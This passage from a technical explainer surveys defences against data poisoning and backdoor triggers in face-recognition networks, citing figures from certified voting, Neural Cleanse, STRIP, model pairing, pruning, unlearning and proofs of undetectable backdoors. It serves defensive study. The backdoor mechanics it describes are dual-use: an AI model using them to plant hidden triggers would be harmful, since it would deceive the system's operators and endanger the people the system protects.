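The guarantee holds whatever the poison looks like, and it covers removing images as well as adding them. A developer can therefore calculate it from the votes of networks trained on suspect data. If the data contains no more than 225 inserted images, removing them all would not change the answer. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds that voting protects against backdoors, provided the trigger doesn't fool networks trained on clean data.

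Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the system classifies correctly and for which it can guarantee that an attack of a given size won't change the result. The table shows the attack size at which the certified accuracy of Levine and Feizi's system falls to 50%. The total training times are calculated from their times per network on one graphics processor.

| Dataset | Networks | Accuracy without an attack | Insertions or deletions at 50% certified accuracy | Total training time |
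| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.52% | none | 5 hours |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.20% | 20 | 2.2 hours |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 55.90% | 4 | 2.7 hours |

A set of $k$ networks can never tolerate more than $k/2$ insertions, but adding networks leaves fewer images to train each one. On CIFAR-10, the individual networks were right 56% of the time when there were 50 of them and 23% when there were 1,000. Even the best CIFAR-10 setting guarantees half of the answers against only nine insertions among 50,000 images, and its accuracy is 70%, compared with 92% to 93% in Tran and colleagues' tests.

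The guarantee is much stronger if the attacker can change only labels, as a dishonest labeller might. The developer can then learn features from all the images without using their labels, and divide only the labels among the networks. With 1,000 networks, Levine and Feizi kept 89.02% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and guaranteed the classification of half of the test images against 392 changed labels.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the general guarantee by using each image to train several networks, chosen by a fixed plan. There may not be much room for further improvement. The Lethal Dose Conjecture holds that if a task needs at least $n$ clean examples, a training set of $N$ can withstand only on the order of $N/n$ poisoned ones. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), voting among networks trained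 on separate groups of images already comes within a constant factor of this limit if the networks learn from as few examples as possible.

### Random samples and random noise

Bagging trains each network on a small random sample of the data instead of a fixed group. Suppose an attacker replaces 50 of 50,000 images and each network trains on 100 images drawn at random. The probability that a sample contains no poisoned images is $0.999^{100}$, or about 90.5%. If Alice would get 60% of the votes and Bob 30% without the poison, the attack can move at most 9.5% of the votes from Alice to Bob, and Alice still wins by 50.5% to 39.5%.

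These percentages are defined for an unlimited number of networks. A developer can train only a finite number and has to estimate the percentages, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. Levine and Feizi say the bagging results available at the time were weaker than theirs for the median MNIST and CIFAR-10 image.

Randomised smoothing instead adds random noise to the training images, trains many networks on different noisy copies, and takes a vote. The noise hides small changes to the pixels. In an early version called RAB, every network trains on the whole dataset, so the noise has to hide the changes to all the poisoned images together. If the attacker changes each of $m$ images by $r$, the total change is $r\sqrt m$.

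*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) combines random sampling with noise, because sampling reduces the change that the noise has to hide. Suppose 260 images are poisoned in a set of about 13,000 handwritten 1s and 7s, or 2% of the set. RAB has to hide a change of about $16r$. A random sample of 100 images contains two poisoned ones on average, which makes a change of only about $1.4r$.

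They tested this on the 1s and 7s with a backdoor that could change each training and test image by a total of 1, equivalent to turning one black pixel white. RAB gave no useful guarantee above a poison rate of 0.5%, but the combined method still had over 45% certified accuracy at 2%. In another test, on all ten digits and without a trigger, the added noise gave almost no advantage over plain bagging once the attacker could change each image by 2.

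A visible trigger on a face is far beyond those limits. Le Roux and colleagues' noise patch covers 15 by 15 pixels in three colours, or 675 values. If each value changes by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images is about 10. The method also takes a lot of computation. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 networks for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

Defending against changed labels may take fewer networks. Levine and Feizi's guarantee assumes that a single wrong label can change a network's vote, but many networks would need dozens. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate how many wrong labels each network can withstand. Suppose ten networks vote 8 to 2 and the leading answer wins ties. An attacker has to change four votes to change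 the result, so Levine and Feizi's method guarantees it against three wrong labels. If changing each vote takes 20 wrong labels, the system can withstand 79.

In one CIFAR-10 test, ten networks withstood 219 changed labels for the median correctly classified image, while 1,000 networks withstood 173. On MNIST, 12 networks withstood 356 and 1,200 networks withstood 82. The calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks, so it is approximate for real ones. It also assumes that the attacker can't add or alter images.

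*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* calculates limits on how far poison could shift an ordinary network's weights during training, without using voting. The paper acknowledges that voting works with larger models. Mohgaonkar and colleagues say that such limits can become too loose to use within a few training steps, especially with many classes. A face dataset with 85,000 names, each a class, would be an extreme case.

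### Why voting suits faces badly

Dividing a face dataset leaves very few photographs of each person in each group. With an average of 68 photographs per person, the developer could make at most 68 groups and still have one photograph of an average person in each. Even a unanimous vote would tolerate no more than 34 inserted images, fewer than the 57 sunglasses images in Chen and colleagues' attack. Assigning the photographs at random would leave about 37% of the groups with no photograph of that person.

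Splitting the training images into groups can stop smaller attacks if there are more photographs of each person. Chen and colleagues' dataset averaged about 468 photographs per person, so each of 50 groups would contain about nine. Five copies of one poisoned photograph could corrupt at most five networks, and a clear majority would outvote them. The drawback is that each network would learn every face from only about nine photographs.

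An embedding system adds another problem because it produces no names to vote on. Averaging embeddings from separately trained networks wouldn't work either, since each network arranges faces differently. Instead, the developer could store one template per network and have each network vote to accept or refuse the visitor.

Because recognition is open-set, such a system could divide the training data by person. Each of the 50 groups would contain all the photographs of about 1,700 people, so an attack under one name would corrupt only one network, however many photographs it used. An attacker could respond by using many names. Each network would also be much less accurate than one trained on all 85,000 people, and every visit to the door would take 50 times as much computation. None of the certified defences above was tested with this arrangement.

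A guarantee for the stored template looks more practical. Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, classify a new image by its distances from a few labelled examples, after discarding the largest and smallest distances. A door system using this method might keep ten enrolled images, discard the three largest and three smallest distances, and average the other four. If an attacker has planted three images of himself, his distances might be 0, 0, 0 and seven values near 1.4. The system discards the three zeros, so the average stays near 1.4 and the door stays locked. The nearest-image rule would have accepted him after one planted image.

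On Tiered-ImageNet, a dataset of general photographs, their method had 92% certified accuracy when the attacker could replace three of the labelled examples, compared with 70% for an earlier method, FCert. Part of that advantage comes from comparing images with written class names, which wouldn't help recognise employee 117, so FCert's figure may be the better guide for faces. The calculation is fast and needs no retraining. But the guarantee assumes that the embedding network is clean, and in the door example it would no longer hold if the attacker planted a fourth image.

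## Detecting and removing a backdoor after training

A firm that buys a trained recogniser can't filter the training images or change the training method. It has the network, the pictures submitted for recognition, and perhaps some trusted photographs. It can use these to search the network for a trigger, check each incoming picture for one, or retrain the network slightly to erase a backdoor.

### Searching for the smallest trigger

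*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) looks for backdoors by calculating, for each identity, the smallest change to the photographs that makes the network identify every face as that person. Making a clean network identify everyone as Bob takes large changes. If the network has learned to identify anyone wearing purple sunglasses as Bob, adding the sunglasses is enough.

They describe a change by a pattern of colours, $\Delta$, and a mask, $m$, and write $A(x,m,\Delta)$ for the altered photograph. The pattern covers the face as Chen and colleagues' pasted glasses did, except that the mask can take any value between 0 and 1 at each pixel, so the pattern can be partly transparent. The search then works as follows:

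1. Choose an identity $t$ and find the pattern and mask that minimise

$$\ell\big(t,\,f(A(x,m,\Delta))\big)+\lambda\,\|m\|_1\quad\text{over the trusted photographs }x.$$

2. Adjust $\lambda$ during the search so that more than 99% of the photographs come out as $t$.
3. Record the size of the mask, $s_t=\|m\|_1$, which is the sum of its values.
4. Repeat for every identity, and flag any whose mask is unusually small.

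Here $f$ is the network and $\ell$ is its loss when the desired answer is $t$. The second term keeps the mask small. To decide what counts as unusually small, Wang, Yao and colleagues calculate an anomaly index:

$$a_t=\frac{|s_t-\operatorname{median}(s)|}{1.4826\times\operatorname{median}_j\,|s_j-\operatorname{median}(s)|}.$$

The rule flags an identity if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. For example, if seven identities have masks of size 20, 80, 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110, the median is 95 and the median distance from it is 10. The rule flags the first identity, which has an index of $75/14.8\approx5.1$, but not the second, which has an index of 1.0.

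Researchers tested the method on six backdoored networks, four of which recognised faces. In two of the face networks, the backdoor came from poisoned training images with a small white square in the corner. In the other two, a supplier had designed a trigger to excite particular neurons and retuned the network to respond to it. The index was above 3 for all six networks and below 2 for their clean counterparts. On the network with 1,283 people, the method could detect squares covering up to 39% of the image, far more than a pair of glasses covers.

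The same network also produced 23 false alarms. If mask sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of clean identities would fall below the cut-off by chance, which is about 29 out of 1,283 or nearly 2,000 out of 85,000. The clean version of the network produced no false alarms, though, so the normal distribution is only a rough guide.

### The cost, and the missing names

The search took 14.6 seconds per identity on one graphics processor, or 5.2 hours for 1,283 people. For the larger networks, with 2,622 people, it could take up to 17 days. At those speeds, a network trained on 85,000 people would take between two weeks and a year and a half.

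Wang, Yao and colleagues cut the time from 5.2 hours to 1.3 by stopping each search early, then finishing the searches only for the 100 most suspicious identities and another 100 chosen at random. The shorter method found the same infected identity, with nine false alarms instead of 23, but its first stage still has to examine every identity.

A backdoor that works for only one wearer takes much longer to find, because no small change makes the model identify everybody as the target. The buyer would have to search every pair of source and target. With 1,283 people, there are about 1.6 million pairs, which would take roughly nine months at 14.6 seconds each.

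The formula can't be applied at all to an embedding network, which has no output for Bob and therefore no $t$. The buyer could instead search for a small pattern that brings everyone's embeddings close together, as the insider attack requires. But this search gives only one pattern, with none for other identities to compare it with. Finding such a pattern wouldn't prove tampering either, since the FIBA pattern also works on clean networks.

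### From a pattern to a pair of glasses

The recovered pattern may look nothing like the attacker's trigger, so a guard may not be able to learn from it what object to look for. For one of the supplier's backdoors, the recovered mask had a size of 311, compared with 3,481 for the original, and lay in a different part of the image.

Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, therefore add a search through real objects. They first find a pattern $v$ that minimises

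$$\mathbb E_x\big[\mathcal L(t,f(x+v))+\lambda_1\,\mathrm{TV}(v)+\lambda_2\|v\|_1\big].$$

$\mathrm{TV}$ adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so the search favours solid shapes over scattered dots. They then collect pictures of 50 hats, masks, bow ties, fake moustaches and pairs of sunglasses from the web. For each object, they find the position and size that best fit the pattern, paste the object onto clean faces, and measure how often the network gives the target's name.

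Raj and colleagues poisoned 50 DeepID networks, each with a different accessory as the trigger, and another ten with two accessories that triggered the backdoor only when both were present. The networks recognised the same 1,283 people as in Chen and colleagues' experiment. For the search, Raj and colleagues used 200 clean images, which a buyer could realistically collect. The table shows how often an object of the right type and colour was among the five best candidates.

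| Search | One trigger, 50 candidate objects | One trigger, 151 candidate objects | Two triggers together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raj and colleagues | 74% | 68% | 20% |
| Pattern without the TV term, as in *Neural Cleanse* | 66% | 60% | 10% |
| Every object at many positions and sizes | 56% | 38% | 0% |

The objects it found often triggered the backdoor even when they weren't the ones the attacker had chosen. In the two-trigger networks, they caused the network to output the target's name 88.55% of the time on average. A guard who banned only those objects could still miss the ones the attacker used.

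These figures assume that the buyer knows the network has a backdoor and whom it targets. When Raj and colleagues tested whether the method could pick out poisoned networks, it flagged 94% of them but also half of the clean ones. If one network in 100 on the market had a backdoor, fewer than 2% of the flagged networks would be poisoned. The researchers suggest that many false alarms are accidental triggers that the network does respond to. Finding these may be useful, but it doesn't tell a buyer whether a supplier is dishonest.

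### Checking pictures at the door

A buyer can also wait for somebody to use the trigger. STRIP, which Gao and colleagues published in 2019, blends each incoming photograph with several clean photographs of other people. Blending an ordinary face with other faces confuses the network. A strong trigger survives the blending, so the network keeps giving the same name with high confidence. The test measures the average entropy of the $N$ answers,

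$$H=-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_i p_{n,i}\log_2p_{n,i},$$

where $p_{n,i}$ is the probability that the network gives person $i$ for the $n$th blend. If each answer divides the probability equally among four people, $H$ is 2. If the network is 99% sure of Bob every time and gives the remaining 1% to one other person, $H$ is about 0.08, and the system raises an alarm.

STRIP needs some clean photographs but no access to the network's weights. According to Wahida and colleagues, it lowers accuracy on clean images by about 2% and has trouble detecting natural-looking triggers. It would probably also miss a backdoor that works for only one wearer, because blending changes the wearer's face. In an embedding system, the test could check whether the blends keep matching the same template, but this version would need to be evaluated separately.

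*Neural Cleanse* also describes a filter for a buyer who has already recovered a trigger. The filter records which neurons the trigger activates and rejects images that activate them strongly. When set to reject 5% of clean images, it missed fewer than 1.63% of triggered images if the backdoor came from poisoned training data. For the two supplier backdoors, it missed 4.3% and 28.5%.

### Asking a vision-language model

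Wahida and colleagues check photographs for triggers without examining the recogniser. They give each photograph to five commercial vision-language models, with a prompt to look for stickers, unnatural makeup, inserted accessories and other signs of a trigger. If at least three models flag it, the system treats the photograph as poisoned.

The vote correctly classified 95 of 100 PubFig images and 99 of 100 images from Labeled Faces in the Wild. It caught all 27 poisoned faces in the two sets and wrongly flagged six of the 173 clean ones. Because the sets contained only 27 poisoned faces, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%. Among the individual models, GPT-4.1 made no mistakes on either face dataset, while Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged almost half of the clean PubFig images. Newer models have since replaced both.

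The prompt is meant to detect accessories that look digitally inserted, and a real pair of sunglasses worn at the door wouldn't look that way. If the models flagged all sunglasses, they would stop many honest visitors. The firm would also have to send photos of its employees' faces to outside companies, which Wahida and colleagues acknowledge creates privacy problems and delays.

Their second step tries to neutralise the trigger. It makes small changes to the flagged photograph $x$ so that a classifier trained only on clean data gives the correct name, $y$:

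$$x\leftarrow x-\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\mathcal L(f_{\text{clean}}(x),y)\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the method limits the total change to each pixel. The researchers report 100% success, but this is weak evidence that the step removes triggers, because they counted a success when the clean classifier gave the name that the procedure had pushed it towards. The largest change to a pixel averaged 22% of the full brightness range on PubFig and 33% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, and an optimiser with this much freedom could probably make the classifier give almost any name.

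The method also needs a clean classifier and the visitor's true name, and the buyer usually has neither. A buyer who had a clean classifier could use it in place of the suspect network. If the system used the name that the visitor claims instead of the true one, the added noise would help an impostor pass.

### Comparing two networks

Unnervik and colleagues designed model pairing for embedding networks and the one-to-one attack. None of the ten earlier detection methods in their comparison had been tested on open-set recognition. Model pairing runs every photograph through two networks and checks whether they agree about the face. In the Bruce Lee example, a clean network would still place Lee near his own photographs when he shows the trigger, so it would disagree with the backdoored one.

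Two networks arrange faces differently, so the buyer first has to translate one network's embeddings into the other's:

$$e_{\text{translated}}=W e_{\text{probe}}+c.$$

Training the matrix $W$ and the vector $c$ on about 13,000 unlabelled faces takes seconds on an ordinary graphics processor. The system then calculates the cosine similarity between the translated embedding and the second network's own embedding, and raises an alarm if the similarity is too low.

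The test used FaceNets with planted backdoors, clean FaceNets, and a clean network from the InsightFace project. The table shows the share of triggered pictures that the system missed when its threshold was set to flag 1% or 5% of ordinary faces. The reference network is the one whose embedding space the system uses.

| Reference network | Other network | Large trigger, missed at 1% and 5% | Small trigger, missed at 1% and 5% |
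| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backdoored FaceNet | Clean FaceNet | 0.6%, 0% | 11.1%, 4.2% |
| Backdoored FaceNet | InsightFace | 36.6%, 1.9% | 33.2%, 4.9% |
| InsightFace | Backdoored FaceNet | 49.3%, 12.8% | 32.4%, 6.6% |
| Backdoored FaceNet | Backdoored FaceNet | 31.2%, 2.0% | 12.2%, 3.6% |

At a false alarm rate of 5%, the system catches most attacks, but an office where 200 employees enter once a day would have about ten false alarms a day. At a rate of 1%, it would have about two, but the system would miss 22% of pictures containing the trigger on average.

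The last row shows that neither network has to be clean, as long as their backdoors differ. A trusted network is still useful, because an alarm doesn't show which network is backdoored. The pair fails if both contain the same backdoor. Unnervik and colleagues think this would be hard to arrange, since the buyer can get the networks from different suppliers. With data poisoning it may be easier than they suggest, because two honest suppliers could train on the same poisoned public dataset. All five networks in Le Roux and colleagues' study, for example, were trained on MS1MV2. The buyer should therefore choose networks trained on different photographs. The buyer must also pay to run both networks on every visit.

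### Repairing the network

Fine-pruning is a way to repair a backdoored network without knowing the trigger. *Backdoor Attack with Mode Mixture Latent Modification* (2024) describes it as removing neurons that stay inactive on clean images, since some of them may respond only to the trigger, and then fine-tuning the smaller network. Wang, Yao and colleagues found that fine-pruning quickly lowered the accuracy of their traffic-sign network.

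One defence uses the recovered trigger to choose which neurons to remove. In a network trained to recognise 1,283 people, pruning the second-to-last layer reduced the attack's success rate to 1.6%, but accuracy fell from 97.55% to 81.4%. That layer has only 160 neurons, and many of them also help to recognise faces without the trigger. Pruning the last convolutional layer instead reduced the attack's success rate to below 1% and lowered accuracy by less than 0.8 percentage points.

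How well pruning works depends on how closely the recovered trigger matches the real one. On one supplier backdoor, removing 30% of the neurons cut the recovered trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the original trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A buyer who tested only the recovered trigger would think the repair had mostly worked.

Retraining was more reliable. Wang, Yao and colleagues pasted the recovered trigger onto a fifth of the photographs in a clean set, kept the correct names as labels, and trained the network on the set once, which they call unlearning. For comparison, they trained on clean photographs alone. The table shows the success rate of the attacker's original trigger on the four face networks.

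| Network | Before repair | Clean photographs only | With the recovered trigger | Clean accuracy, before and after using the trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,283 people, poisoned data | 97.2% | 95.1% | 6.7% | 97.5%, 97.9% |
| 65 people, poisoned data | 97.0% | 93.3% | 6.1% | 95.7%, 97.4% |
| 2,622 people, supplier's square | 99.9% | 10.9% | 3.7% | 70.8%, 79.2% |
| 2,622 people, supplier's watermark | 97.6% | 0% | 0% | 71.4%, 78.8% |

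Fine-tuning on clean photographs hardly affected the backdoors from poisoned data. None of those photographs showed the trigger, so they didn't train the network to respond to it differently. Fine-tuning weakened the supplier's backdoors more, probably because they depended on a few retuned neurons.

A remaining success rate of 6.7% may still be too high for a system that unlocks a door. If attempts were independent, an attacker would get in within ten tries about half the time. The repair also needed a lot of data, using a tenth of the training set (about 37,600 photographs) for the network with 1,283 people and the whole set for the one with 65. False alarms matter less, since retraining against wrongly flagged identities reduced accuracy by less than 1%.

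An attacker can plant several triggers for one name, and each search tends to find only one of them. On a traffic-sign network with nine triggers, three rounds of searching and retraining reduced the success rate of every trigger to below 5%.

None of these repairs was tested on an embedding network. One possible adaptation is to train the network to give a face the same embedding with and without the recovered pattern.

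### Removing the influence of known poison

"Unlearning" more often means removing the influence of particular training images without retraining from scratch. The developer can do this because it has the training set, but the buyer usually can't.

Machine unlearning often fails to remove the effects of poisoned data (Pawelczyk et al., *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, 2024). *MUBox* (2025), an evaluation of unlearning methods, assumes that the developer has already identified the poisoned images, yet its results still varied considerably with the type of attack and the attack's settings. One method kept its accuracy on CIFAR-10 when removing 2,500 mislabelled images, but not when removing 5,000.

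Developers rarely know about every poisoned image. Researchers normally judge unlearning methods against retraining from scratch, but Schoepf and Foster point out in *Potion* (2024) that retraining fails when some poisoned images remain, because they plant the backdoor again. In Le Roux and colleagues' tests, 2,900 poisoned images were enough for a nearly perfect attack, so a developer who found half of a set of 5,800 and retrained without them could end up with the same backdoor.

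Schoepf and Foster's method removes a trigger when the developer has found only some of the poisoned images. Its average loss of accuracy was 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for an earlier method. The developer still has to find some poisoned images before using it.

### Attacks without a trigger, and triggers nobody can find

Most of these methods look for a pattern that works on many faces. Five copies of one man's photograph labelled with another person's name create no such pattern. Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2021) report that existing detectors fail against such attacks because they depend on reconstructing a trigger or recognising its strong features. They propose a separate defence. Model pairing might help, since a second network trained on other data would still recognise the man correctly. However, it would detect the attack only when the system processed an image of him, and Unnervik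 and colleagues didn't test this case.

A search can also come too early to find a backdoor like BadBone, which stays inactive until the buyer customises the model.

Some backdoors may be impossible to find in practice. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will detect. In one construction, tiny details of the input trigger the backdoor if they form a valid digital signature. A buyer who can run the model but not inspect it would have to forge a signature to trigger it, because only the attacker has the key. Another construction hides the backdoor even from a buyer who can inspect the weights, but only for certain simple kinds of model.

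The attacker in these proofs controls training and can build the signature check into the model. An attacker who only poisons photographs has to rely on ordinary training to teach the network the trigger. The proofs are a reason to distrust a model from an unknown supplier, but they don't show that backdoors planted through poisoned data are undetectable.
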